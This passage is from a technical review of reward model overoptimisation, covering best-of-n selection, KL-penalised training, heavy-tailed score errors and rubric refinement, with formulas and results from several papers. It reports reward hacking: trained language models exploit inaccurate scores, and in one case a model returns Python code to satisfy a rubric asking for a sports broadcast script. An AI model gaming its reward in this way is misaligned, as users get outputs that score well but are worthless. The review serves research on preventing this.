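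The reason is in the normal density. With mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its logarithm is

$$-\frac{s^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{s\mu}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\mu^2}{2\sigma^2}-\log\sigma+\text{constant}.$$

At large $s$ the first term dominates because it grows as $s^2$, and it depends on the spread but not on the mean. A higher mean adds only an amount proportional to $s$. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that if the noise is normal and its spread is largest at one true value, the winner's true value approaches that value as $n$ grows. So if the worst possible outputs are the noisiest, best-of-$n$ eventually returns one of them.

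### Competition between correct and incorrect answers

For tasks with right and wrong answers, Yano and colleagues compare the highest-scored correct answer with the highest-scored wrong one. Best-of-n succeeds if the correct answer scores higher. If a fraction p of outputs is correct, n draws give about np correct answers and n(1−p) wrong ones. For large m, the highest of m draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is close to $\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$. The first term is fixed and the second grows with m, so the mean matters most at small n and the spread at large n. This gives four patterns, where c stands for correct answers and w for wrong ones.

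| | Correct scores more spread out ($\sigma_c>\sigma_w$) | Incorrect scores more spread out ($\sigma_w>\sigma_c$) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers have the higher mean | Accuracy keeps rising | Accuracy rises, then falls towards zero |
| Incorrect answers have the higher mean | Accuracy falls, then recovers | Accuracy keeps falling |

In the top right case, setting the two approximate maxima equal shows roughly where the incorrect answers catch up:

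$$\mu_c+\sigma_c\sqrt{2\log n}=\mu_w+\sigma_w\sqrt{2\log n}
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
n^*=\exp\!\left[\tfrac12\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^{2}\right].$$

If the means differ by 1, $n^*$ is about 7 when the standard deviations differ by 0.5, about 259 when they differ by 0.3, nearly 3,000 at 0.25, and about 268,000 at 0.2. Small errors in estimating the standard deviations can therefore change $n^*$ by a factor of ten or more.

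Yano and colleagues describe $n^*$ as the scale at which the maxima cross, rather than the exact best n. In the example above, $n^*$ is 7, but accuracy peaks around n = 5. The formula also leaves out p, the fraction of outputs that are correct. If only 10% are correct, the incorrect outputs get nine times as many draws, which helps their maximum score catch up at a smaller n.

Yano and colleagues tested the theory on real scores, using an existing set of 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. The problems covered school and competition maths, formal proofs and programming. The researchers scored the responses with six reward models and simulated best-of-n 1,000 times for each n. They also reported score statistics for each reward model on three combinations of dataset and language model, which gave 18 cases. Correct answers had the higher mean score in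 all 18, and incorrect answers had the larger variance in 16. On individual problems, both conditions held 71% of the time.

Taken literally, the normal formula then predicts an eventual decline on most problems. Yet accuracy over all problems kept rising for the four reward models in the paper's detailed comparison. With the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model based on Qwen3, it rose from 33.5% at n = 32 to 39.5% at n = 8,192. The crossing point may lie beyond that range for many problems, but the scores also aren't normal. This model's scores for incorrect answers passed a goodness-of-fit test for normality in only 9% of the cases tested. On the school maths problems, all six reward models gave incorrect answers a longer tail of low scores than of high ones. Part of the extra variance in these scores probably comes from very low-scoring answers that best-of-n would never choose, so a larger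 variance is a warning sign only if it comes from the upper tail.

Yano and colleagues also looked separately at the cases where accuracy declined, in which the same Skywork model's accuracy fell from 15.7% at n = 32 to 4.9% at n = 8,192. Because they selected these cases for their decline, the result shows how large the effect can be, not how common it is. They then tried stopping early at an estimate of $n^*$, which they made without labels by fitting two normal distributions to the scores and treating the one with the higher mean as the correct answers. In the declining cases, this raised accuracy at a budget of 8,192 from 4.9% to 8.6%, recovering about a third of the loss since the peak. Across all problems, it barely changed accuracy and used 28% fewer draws. So $n^*$ carries some information about real scores, but it is a rough guide.

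### Simulated errors

Gui and colleagues tested their theory in 162 simulated settings, which covered every combination of three distributions of true value, nine kinds of error, and six correlations between score and true value, ranging from 0.5 to 0.95. In each setting, they drew 20,000 sets of up to 512 candidates. In the main part of the grid, true values were spread evenly between about −1.73 and 1.73.

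Neither Gaussian nor Laplace noise produced a decline there. Student-t noise with 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom produced a decline at all six correlations. With 30 degrees of freedom, the chosen output's true value was still rising at n = 512, although in theory it must eventually return to the average.

A higher correlation delayed and shrank the decline but did not prevent it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the best n from 12 to 32 and reduced the drop between the peak and n = 512 from 0.50 to 0.30.

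Twelve further settings used Gaussian noise that was larger either for good outputs or for bad ones. When it was larger for good outputs, the best n was always 512. When it was larger for bad outputs, true value declined in four of six settings. The largest drop was 1.94, and the highest possible true value is 1.73, so the result must have ended below the random average of zero. In one of the declining settings, the score put the better of two outputs first 83% of the time, so good rank accuracy does not rule out a serious decline, at least with simulated errors.

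### Reward models on maths problems

Gui and colleagues tested real reward models. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model, write 256 answers to each of 500 competition maths problems (MATH-500) and 1,319 easier ones (GSM8K). Four reward models scored the same answers in two formats, with and without the question, making 16 combinations of dataset, reward model and format.

Only one of the 16 cases showed a statistically supported decline. When the reward model Tulu-3 8B scored MATH-500 answers without the questions, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and then fell 6 percentage points by n = 256. The top 1% of answers by score were correct less often than the average answer, which the theory requires for a decline that ends below the average.

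Two extra controls complicate the obvious explanation that the questions were missing. In one, the researchers replaced each question with a placeholder marking it as omitted. In the other, they paired each answer with the wrong question. The table gives the results for Tulu-3 8B, with differences in percentage points.

| What the reward model saw | Rank accuracy | Accuracy of top 1% minus average | Best n tested | Drop from best n to n = 256 (95% interval) |
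|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | +5.4 | 64 | 0.5 (−1.2 to 2.2) |
| Answer only | 58% | −3.1 | 4 | 6.0 (3.2 to 8.8) |
| Placeholder and answer | 70% | +4.9 | 96 | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| Wrong question and answer | 61% | +2.3 | 16 | 1.0 (−1.4 to 3.4) |

With the placeholder, the reward model had no more information about the question than in the answer-only format, but the clear decline disappeared. The answer-only format had also presented the answer as if the user had written it. Gui and colleagues therefore conclude that the missing question can't explain the decline by itself, and that the change of role is an important confounder.

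Low rank accuracy alone doesn't explain the decline either. On GSM8K, the same reward model's rank accuracy without the questions was even lower, at 57%, yet there was no supported decline up to n = 256. The model also didn't simply favour long answers. In the failing case, the top-scored 1% were slightly shorter than the rest and less likely to mark a final answer in the expected way.

The failure on MATH-500 extended beyond a narrow upper tail. When the researchers considered every n instead of a grid, the best was 3, which, given the weight $u^n(1-u)$, suggests that Q turns downward near the 75th percentile. A problem affecting so much of the score range could show up in an ordinary measure such as rank accuracy, which did fall sharply here.

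### The first measurements of the decline

Researchers had often seen strong optimisation against a reward model make outputs worse, but measuring the effect carefully takes a very large number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurement by replacing the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and selected outputs with those. They treated the gold model's score as the true value of each output.

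They described the results in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the selected outputs and the base policy. For best-of-n they used the formula $d^2=\log n-(n-1)/n$. Measured from the base policy's average, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where the second curve is for reinforcement learning and each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ the decline. Setting the derivatives to zero puts the best-of-n peak at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and the reinforcement learning peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$.

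The best-of-n curve returns to the base policy's average at $d=\alpha/\beta$, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, reaching this point can take a very large number of samples. If the peak were at n = 100, the curve would return to the average at about n = 5 million.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and then tested it up to n = 60,000. The test was a real prediction, although it raised the maximum $d$ only from 2.4 to 3.2. They found that $\beta$ fell smoothly as the trained reward model got larger. Increasing the language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters barely changed where the gold score peaked, which suggests that the decline depended mainly on the reward model, but they compared only two language model sizes.

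Independent Gaussian noise can't explain these curves, because the average true value would keep rising with the score, as in the shrinkage formula. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that selection favours outputs unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores even after extra length stops helping. Noisier scores for bad outputs could produce a similar peak, and a curve of average gold scores wouldn't show which cause was responsible.

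The gold model is also a weakness of the design because, as a reward model, it may share errors with the models trained on its preferences. The experiment can't detect outputs that both the gold model and the trained models overrate. Gao and colleagues also note that the experiment leaves out any gap between what judges prefer and what people want.

### What later work changed

Gao and colleagues found that more training comparisons gave better gold scores, but they didn't find a clean formula for how much better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They model true values as independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, they prove that no method can gain more than

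$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

over the base policy's average. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The best of that many normal draws exceeds the average by at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$, so even a perfect reading of the comparisons can't support a larger gain.

To test this, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and recorded the highest gold score for any n up to 8,192. For the smallest reward model, the peak gain was nearly linear in both $\sqrt{\log M}$ ($R^2=0.992$) and $\log M$ (0.990), while $\sqrt{M}$ fitted less well (0.80). The tests clearly favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ only for the two larger reward models. Both logarithmic formulas imply steeply diminishing returns. If the gain were exactly proportional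 to $\sqrt{\log M}$, 500 times as many comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, would raise it by only 40%. The theory's ceiling stops rising as K grows, so it can indicate when further optimisation stops being useful, but it doesn't predict how far true value will then fall.

Methods such as direct preference optimisation train the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. According to Aouad and colleagues, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in these methods, so removing the separate reward model doesn't remove the problem.

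Later tests with verifiable answers also suggest that a decline is less common than the curves of Gao and colleagues might imply. Under their best-of-n formula, the gold model's score always falls eventually if $\beta$ is positive. But Gui and colleagues found support for a decline in only one of 16 combinations up to n = 256, and upper-tail failures were also rare in their larger test on 65 public pairs of task and reward model. In the detailed results of Yano and colleagues, overall accuracy was still rising at n = 8,192, although it fell steeply on some problems. These findings are compatible with the earlier ones because the later studies measured correctness instead of a gold model's score and mostly used larger reward models, for which Gao and colleagues would also have predicted a weaker decline.

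## What changes when a model is trained against the score?

Training a language model against the score, usually with a KL penalty, changes the model instead of choosing among its outputs. If scores are spread evenly over a fixed range, training gives the top of the range about as much weight as best-of-n does. With other score distributions, training can give very rare outputs far more weight than best-of-n does.

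### The optimum of penalised training

For a single prompt, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$. The solution multiplies each output's base probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\bigl[e^{r(y)/\beta}\bigr].$$

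To see why, take logarithms, which gives $r(y)=\beta\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y))+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this for the score turns the objective into

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence is zero if $\pi=\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this reweighting exponential tilting and notes that ordinary prediction error poorly matches the goal of training, because the policy depends on the exponential of the score.

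Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The top tenth of outputs then receives a share

$$\frac{e^{1/\beta}-e^{0.9/\beta}}{e^{1/\beta}-1}$$

of the trained policy's probability, which is 15% at $\beta=1$ and 63% at $\beta=0.1$. The table also applies the reweighting to the earlier example in which scores are right except in the top 1%, where they are 0.5 too high.

| β | Share of top 10% | Share of top 1% | Average score | Average true value | Overstatement |
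|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 10% | 1% | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 15% | 1.6% | 0.582 | 0.574 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 63% | 9.5% | 0.900 | 0.852 | 0.048 |
| 0.01 | almost all | 63% | 0.990 | 0.674 | 0.316 |
| 0.001 | almost all | almost all | 0.999 | 0.499 | 0.500 |

With evenly spread scores, training at a small $\beta$ is nearly the same as best-of-n with $n=1/\beta$. Best-of-10 takes 65% of its outputs from the top tenth. True value therefore rises and then falls, as it does with best-of-n. These values of $\beta$ are meaningful only relative to the scale of the scores, and real training often stops well short of the optimum.

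### Rare outputs can take over

Best-of-n never multiplies an output's probability by more than n. The exponential reweighting has no fixed ceiling, because the multiplier depends on how far an output's score exceeds the others. Suppose ordinary outputs score 0.5 and are worth 0.5, but one output in a million scores 1 and is worth nothing. The ECE is 0.000001. At $\beta=0.05$, the worthless outputs gain a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, relative to the rest, and make up 2.2% of the optimal policy's outputs. Halving $\beta$ to 0.025 squares that factor and raises their share to 99.8%. Best-of-n would need about 700,000 draws to return one of them half the time.

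A calibration test would almost certainly miss these outputs, because a sample of 10,000 from the base policy has only a 1% chance of containing one. Training can also reach outputs that no feasible sample would contain, because it changes the policy in many small steps and draws new outputs after each one. An output that was very rare at first can become common if each step makes something similar to it more likely.

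The KL divergence from the base policy gives a rough idea of how strongly training has selected for high scores. By the best-of-n formula in the last section, a divergence of 4.5 corresponds to n = 256, 10 to n of about 60,000, and 50 to n of about $10^{22}$. These figures are inexact because some of the divergence may come from changes that have little to do with the score. But they show why a test on the base policy's outputs may reveal little about the outputs of a heavily trained model.

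*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes the resulting decline to distribution shift. Developers fit the reward model to the starting policy's outputs, but training keeps moving the policy away from them. Refitting the reward model during training, with more weight on the comparisons most relevant to the current policy, significantly improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks, which supports the view that the shift causes part of the decline.

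A KL penalty limits how far training shifts the model's outputs, but it doesn't correct the score. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that training with the penalty still maximises a wrong score, just over a smaller set of policies. It also cites recent large-scale training runs, mainly for reasoning tasks, that used no KL penalty. Without the penalty, the optimal policy produces only the highest-scoring outputs.

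### Errors at the top and errors at the bottom

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, used the exponential formula to ask which scoring errors do the most damage. They assume that true values under the base policy are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that a function $f$ turns each true value into a score. They also assume that the scores have the same even spread, so $f$ can rearrange outputs but can't stretch the scale. Under these assumptions, their theorem gives the trained policy's average true value as

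$$\int_0^1 f^{-1}(u)\,w_\beta(u)\,du,\qquad w_\beta(u)=\frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)},$$

where $f^{-1}(u)$ is the true value of an output with score $u$. This has the same form as the formula for best-of-n, with $f^{-1}$ as the response curve and the weight $w_\beta(u)$ in place of $n u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence depends only on $\beta$, because every permitted $f$ produces the same distribution of scores. Differences in true value at a given $\beta$ therefore come entirely from where the errors lie.

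Zhang and colleagues compared scores that reverse the order of the best outputs with scores that reverse the order of the worst. Here is the average true value from their formula when half of all outputs are in reverse order.

| β | All scores right | Bottom half reversed | Top half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

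The two faulty reward models have the same ECE (0.125) and the same rank accuracy (75%). At $\beta=1$ they are almost equally useful. At $\beta=0.01$, training on the one that is wrong at the bottom gives a nearly perfect policy, while training on the one that is wrong at the top gives a policy barely better than the base policy's average of 0.50. If only a tenth of the outputs are reversed, the loss at $\beta=0.1$ is about 0.01 when those outputs are at the top and about 0.000001 when they are at the bottom.

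They also found that if a score ranks the top 10% of outputs correctly, training against it soon comes close to the best possible result as the KL divergence grows, even if the score is wrong about all the others. They conclude that accuracy among high-quality outputs is enough to guide training well. But the formula gives weight to outputs with high scores, which may not be good outputs. In their examples the top-scored group and the truly best group are the same, so no bad output gets a top score. A real reward model could rank excellent answers perfectly and still fail because it scores some terrible answers even higher.

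The theorem also assumes that $f$ gives equal scores to equally good outputs. This leaves out random error, but replacing $f^{-1}$ with the response curve $Q(u)$ fixes that. The assumption that the spread of scores is fixed is more restrictive, because it rules out cases like the one-in-a-million output above, where a few scores lie far from the rest. Finally, the theorem describes the optimum but not how long training takes to reach it.

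### Rubrics refined on good and great responses

To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues used rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria for a given prompt. A language model checks which criteria a response meets, and the score is the weighted share that it meets. They had GPT-4.1 write a rubric from each prompt, then showed it two responses, asked what distinguished them, and had it revise the rubric accordingly.

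The pair came from either a "good" model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) or a "great" one (Gemini 2.5 Pro). For other rubrics, GPT-4.1 made several rounds of revisions, each time comparing the two responses that scored highest under the current rubric. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base against each type of rubric, and GPT-4.1 compared the trained model's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the trained model won, with results for general prompts in the first two columns.

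| Training | Filtered prompts | LMArena prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating great responses | 35.9 | 29.6 | 25.8 | 26.0 |
| Initial rubric | 31.3 | 29.7 | 21.7 | 37.2 |
| One good pair | 33.5 | 32.8 | 22.4 | 39.1 |
| One great pair | 36.8 | 33.1 | 26.5 | 42.2 |
| Four great pairs | 38.7 | 34.7 | 31.4 | 48.9 |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 39.7 | 35.1 | 34.4 | 49.6 |

One great pair beat one good pair in all four comparisons, though by only 0.3 points on the LMArena prompts. In longer training runs on health and finance prompts, models using the initial or single-pair rubrics peaked early and then declined rapidly. Those using four diverse pairs held up much longer before declining.

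They then measured how often each rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two responses was better. They took high-quality pairs from Qwen3-8B and low-quality pairs from the base model. Ties counted as errors, so figures below 50% don't mean a rubric did worse than guessing.

| Rubric | Agreement on high-quality pairs | Agreement on low-quality pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% |
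| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The comparison between one good pair and one great pair fits the theory best. The great pair made the rubric more accurate on high-quality responses and slightly less accurate on low-quality ones, and the trained model improved. The last two rows fit less well, because adding diversity lowered agreement on high-quality pairs and raised it on low-quality ones, yet win rates rose in every column. With 1,000 prompts, each of these percentages has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so both changes could be noise.

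The experiment also can't fully separate accuracy at the top from other benefits of seeing better responses. A stronger model's answers contain more correct information, which GPT-4.1 can turn into useful criteria for responses of any quality. GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics and judged the results. Zhang and colleagues chose this to avoid a mismatch between the preferences used in training and in evaluation, but the win rates therefore measure success by GPT-4.1's standards.

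### The top moves during training

A rubric refined before training may become inaccurate for the best responses the model produces later. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore revises rubrics at every training step. It compares the highest-scoring response to each prompt with a reference answer from GPT-4.1. If the response has exploited a criterion, a language model rewrites the criterion or adds a rule against the exploit. Otherwise, the language model writes a sharper criterion based on the main difference in quality between the response and the reference answer.

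In one case, a user asked for a sports broadcast script, but the rubric required only a script. The model returned Python code, which satisfied the criterion. The revised rubric required a script for a sports broadcast or announcement.

When Qwen2.5-7B-Base was trained for 300 steps with fixed rubrics, its win rate against the GPT-4.1 answers peaked around step 100 and then gradually fell. Adding two general criteria against exploits delayed the decline until about step 220. With rubrics revised at every step, the win rate was still rising late in training and reached 47%.

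Sharpening criteria without repairing exploited ones raised the win rate quickly at first, but it peaked around step 200 and then fell. Repairing alone kept the win rate fairly stable at a lower level. This suggests that drawing finer distinctions among top responses isn't enough if the model can find bad responses that score well. When the method repaired criteria without reference answers, the trained model did worse than with fixed rubrics on two of three benchmarks.

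### Low average error and high regret

The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026, not the book of the same name) states that a reward model can be accurate on average over the comparisons developers observed, while training still concentrates on outputs whose scores are much too high. The trained policy can then have large regret, meaning that it achieves much less true value than the best available policy.

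A small enough average error guarantees low regret if the test covers every output. Suppose each output has a probability of at least $p$ in the test, and the average absolute error is $\varepsilon$. No output's error can exceed $\varepsilon/p$, because that error alone would push the average above $\varepsilon$. The highest-scored output can therefore be worse than the best output by at most $2\varepsilon/p$, since its score is too high by at most $\varepsilon/p$ and the best output's score is too low by at most $\varepsilon/p$.

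For a language model, this guarantee is useless in practice. A response of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) that each have a probability of one half has a total probability of about $10^{-30}$. The guarantee is informative about such a response only if the average error is smaller than that. Reward models generalise between similar outputs, so their errors are usually far below the worst case, but the average error alone isn't enough to determine how far.

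### Heavy-tailed errors defeat the KL penalty

The exponential formula assumes that $Z$, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the base policy's outputs, is finite. If scores have a heavy upper tail, meaning one that falls more slowly than any exponential, $Z$ is infinite for every $\beta$, and no optimal policy exists however large the penalty is.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that with heavy-tailed scores, a policy can have an average score as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people make it a target. Their construction takes outputs that score above a threshold $t$ and raises their total probability to $c/t$, for some constant $c$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average score. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

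$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(r>t)},$$

where $P(r>t)$ is the probability of such scores under the base policy. For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the cost shrinks towards zero as $t$ increases.

The table below uses a tail with $P(r>t)=1/t^3$ and $c=10$. Outputs above the threshold then score $1.5t$ on average, so the average score rises by about 15 in each row. The last column gives a different measure of how far the policy moves, explained below.

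| Threshold t | Probability above t, base policy | Probability above t, new policy | KL divergence | Rényi divergence of order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1% | 0.15 | 11.5 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 16.1 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 10²¹ | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 20.7 |

In the last row, the average score rises by 15, but 999,999 outputs in a million come from essentially the base policy, so the average true value hardly changes unless true values are also heavy-tailed. If the tail were exponential instead, with $P(r>t)=e^{-t}$, the same procedure would raise the average score by 10 and produce a KL divergence of almost 10 at each of these thresholds.

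The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will produce them. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that a bounded or light-tailed score prevents the problem. They also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true values have no upper limit, the optimal policy's average true value grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero.

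They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The Starling 7B-alpha reward model's scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal. Scores for random strings of tokens were normal for the other model and ambiguous for Starling. A direct search for high-scoring token strings also found nothing dangerous. Using the best one 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible strings, so it can't rule out extreme scores elsewhere.

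Heavy tails are therefore unlikely to explain the declines that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the declines came from errors that depend on true value, which their positive result doesn't cover. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training with imperfect reward models has worked as well as it has.

### A penalty on large probability ratios

A follow-up by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replaces KL with Rényi divergence. The version of order 2 is

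$$\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, whereas Rényi divergence takes the logarithm of the average ratio, so a few very large ratios can dominate it. In the table above, Rényi divergence grows as the threshold rises, while KL shrinks. Limiting Rényi divergence provably limits the rise in average score for a broad family of heavy-tailed scores.

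They tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter language model against a small reward model and evaluating the results with a larger one. To create heavy tails, they raised the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign. This preserves the order of the scores, so best-of-n would have returned the same outputs. But with a KL penalty, the scores from the larger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, they typically rose and levelled off.

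A second test used a language model trained to attack a reward model by searching for token patterns with abnormally high scores, a method that can produce nonsense. The same contrast appeared, which shows that extreme scores don't have to be artificial to cause problems. However, all the runs used $\beta=1$, and Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL, so part of the added stability may come from a stronger overall penalty.

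### Accurate scores that barely differ

The results so far concern where training ends up. How fast it gets there depends on something that neither calibration at the top nor ranking captures. Suppose each output has its own adjustable number $\theta_y$, and the policy's probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta_y}$. Without a KL penalty, the gradient of the average score is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_y}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]=\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y)-\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]\bigr).$$

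If all the likely outputs have nearly the same score, every gradient is close to zero and the policy hardly changes, even if the scores rank the outputs perfectly.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for language models in general. The time needed to raise the average true value by a given amount is at least proportional to $v^{-1/3}$, where $v$ is the variance of the scores under the starting policy, averaged over prompts. Dividing the variance by 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. The paper also proves that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly, if the inaccurate model gives a much higher score to some good output.

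The main experiment used a strong reward model called ArmoRM to supply the "true" values. Five other reward models were trained on ArmoRM's preferences, each with a different mixture of response pairs from the starting policy and pairs from an existing dataset. A sixth kept the order of ArmoRM's scores but compressed the differences between them. All the scores were put on a common scale, so the differences in variance below aren't just differences in units.

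| Reward model | Score variance | Rank accuracy, starting policy's outputs | Rank accuracy, existing dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's outputs only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on the existing dataset only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

When used to train a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, the compressed version of ArmoRM raised true value more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one of the imperfect reward models even did better than ArmoRM itself, although ArmoRM's scores defined true value. Across the six reward models, score variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true value after one epoch, and the average of variance and rank accuracy correlated at 0.94. Six models are too few for precise correlations,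 and the compressed one was designed to separate variance from accuracy.

Accuracy mattered more as training continued. With the imperfect reward models, true value levelled off sooner and could fall. In a separate test of public reward models, one had the highest score variance for every language model. Training against it raised its own score the most but did not produce the highest true value, because its accuracy was poor. The best reward model also differed between language models. None of this carries over to best-of-n, for which Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

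### Errors that training never reaches

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of gradient to examine individual errors. Because the gradient contains the factor $\pi(y)$, an error on an output that is very unlikely at the start has little effect over a limited period of training. In the earlier example, the optimal policy at $\beta=0.025$ consists almost entirely of outputs that the base policy produces once in a million samples. But a training run that draws 10,000 outputs for the prompt will probably never produce one of these outputs, unless training on similar ones makes them more likely.

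Their proof shows that, for simplified policies, if two sets of scores differ only on sufficiently improbable outputs, the policies trained on them stay close up to a chosen time. The maximum initial probability the proof allows for those outputs shrinks exponentially with that time, so the guarantee is much stronger for short training than for long.

Some scoring errors even help training. Shang and colleagues simulated a case in which the best output is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. At the start, the policy was much more likely to produce the mediocre output than the best one. Trained on the true values, it concentrated on the mediocre output and stalled there. When they wrongly scored the mediocre output at −1, the policy moved directly to the best one.

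They found a similar effect when they trained a language model to follow two formatting instructions at once. If the model already followed one much more often than the other, giving half credit for following only one sometimes taught it just the easier instruction, while giving credit only for following both could teach it both. The half-credit score describes partial success more accurately, but it also rewards the model for continuing to follow only one instruction.

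## What does research on abstaining classifiers show about calibration and ranking?

A classifier that can abstain also relies on its highest-scored outputs. In selective prediction, the classifier answers a case only if its confidence passes a threshold, and a person or another system handles the rest. Its confidence corresponds to the reward model's score, and whether its answer is correct corresponds to the true value. Researchers have found that better calibration mostly doesn't improve this kind of selection unless it also changes the order of the cases.

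### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the fraction of cases that the classifier answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the confidence threshold changes. The area under this curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so a lower AURC is better.

Suppose a classifier faces five cases and gets two wrong, the ones with its second-highest and its lowest confidence.

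| Cases answered | Coverage | Selective risk | Selective risk with a perfect ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 40% | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | 60% | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 80% | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 100% | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| Average (AURC) | | 0.297 | 0.130 |

A perfect ordering puts all the correct answers first. The difference between the two averages, here 0.167, is the excess AURC (E-AURC).

E-AURC is supposed to measure only the quality of the ordering, but it also depends on accuracy. If confidence is random, E-AURC on a large test set is $-a\log a$, where $a$ is the classifier's accuracy. That is 0.31 at 60% accuracy and 0.18 at 80%, although the ordering is equally useless in both cases.

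### How much should one confident mistake count?

In the five-case example, moving the first mistake up one place, to the highest confidence, would raise the AURC by 0.20, while moving the other mistake from fifth to fourth would raise it by only 0.05. A confident mistake counts at nearly every level of coverage, and at low coverage it makes up a large share of the few answers given.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object to this weighting. They consider selective risk the right measure for a system with a known threshold, but not something to average over all thresholds. They replace it with generalized risk, which divides the number of accepted mistakes by the number of all cases, including those the classifier declined. The average of generalized risk over coverage is the AUGRC, which is 0.2 in the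 example. For a large test it equals

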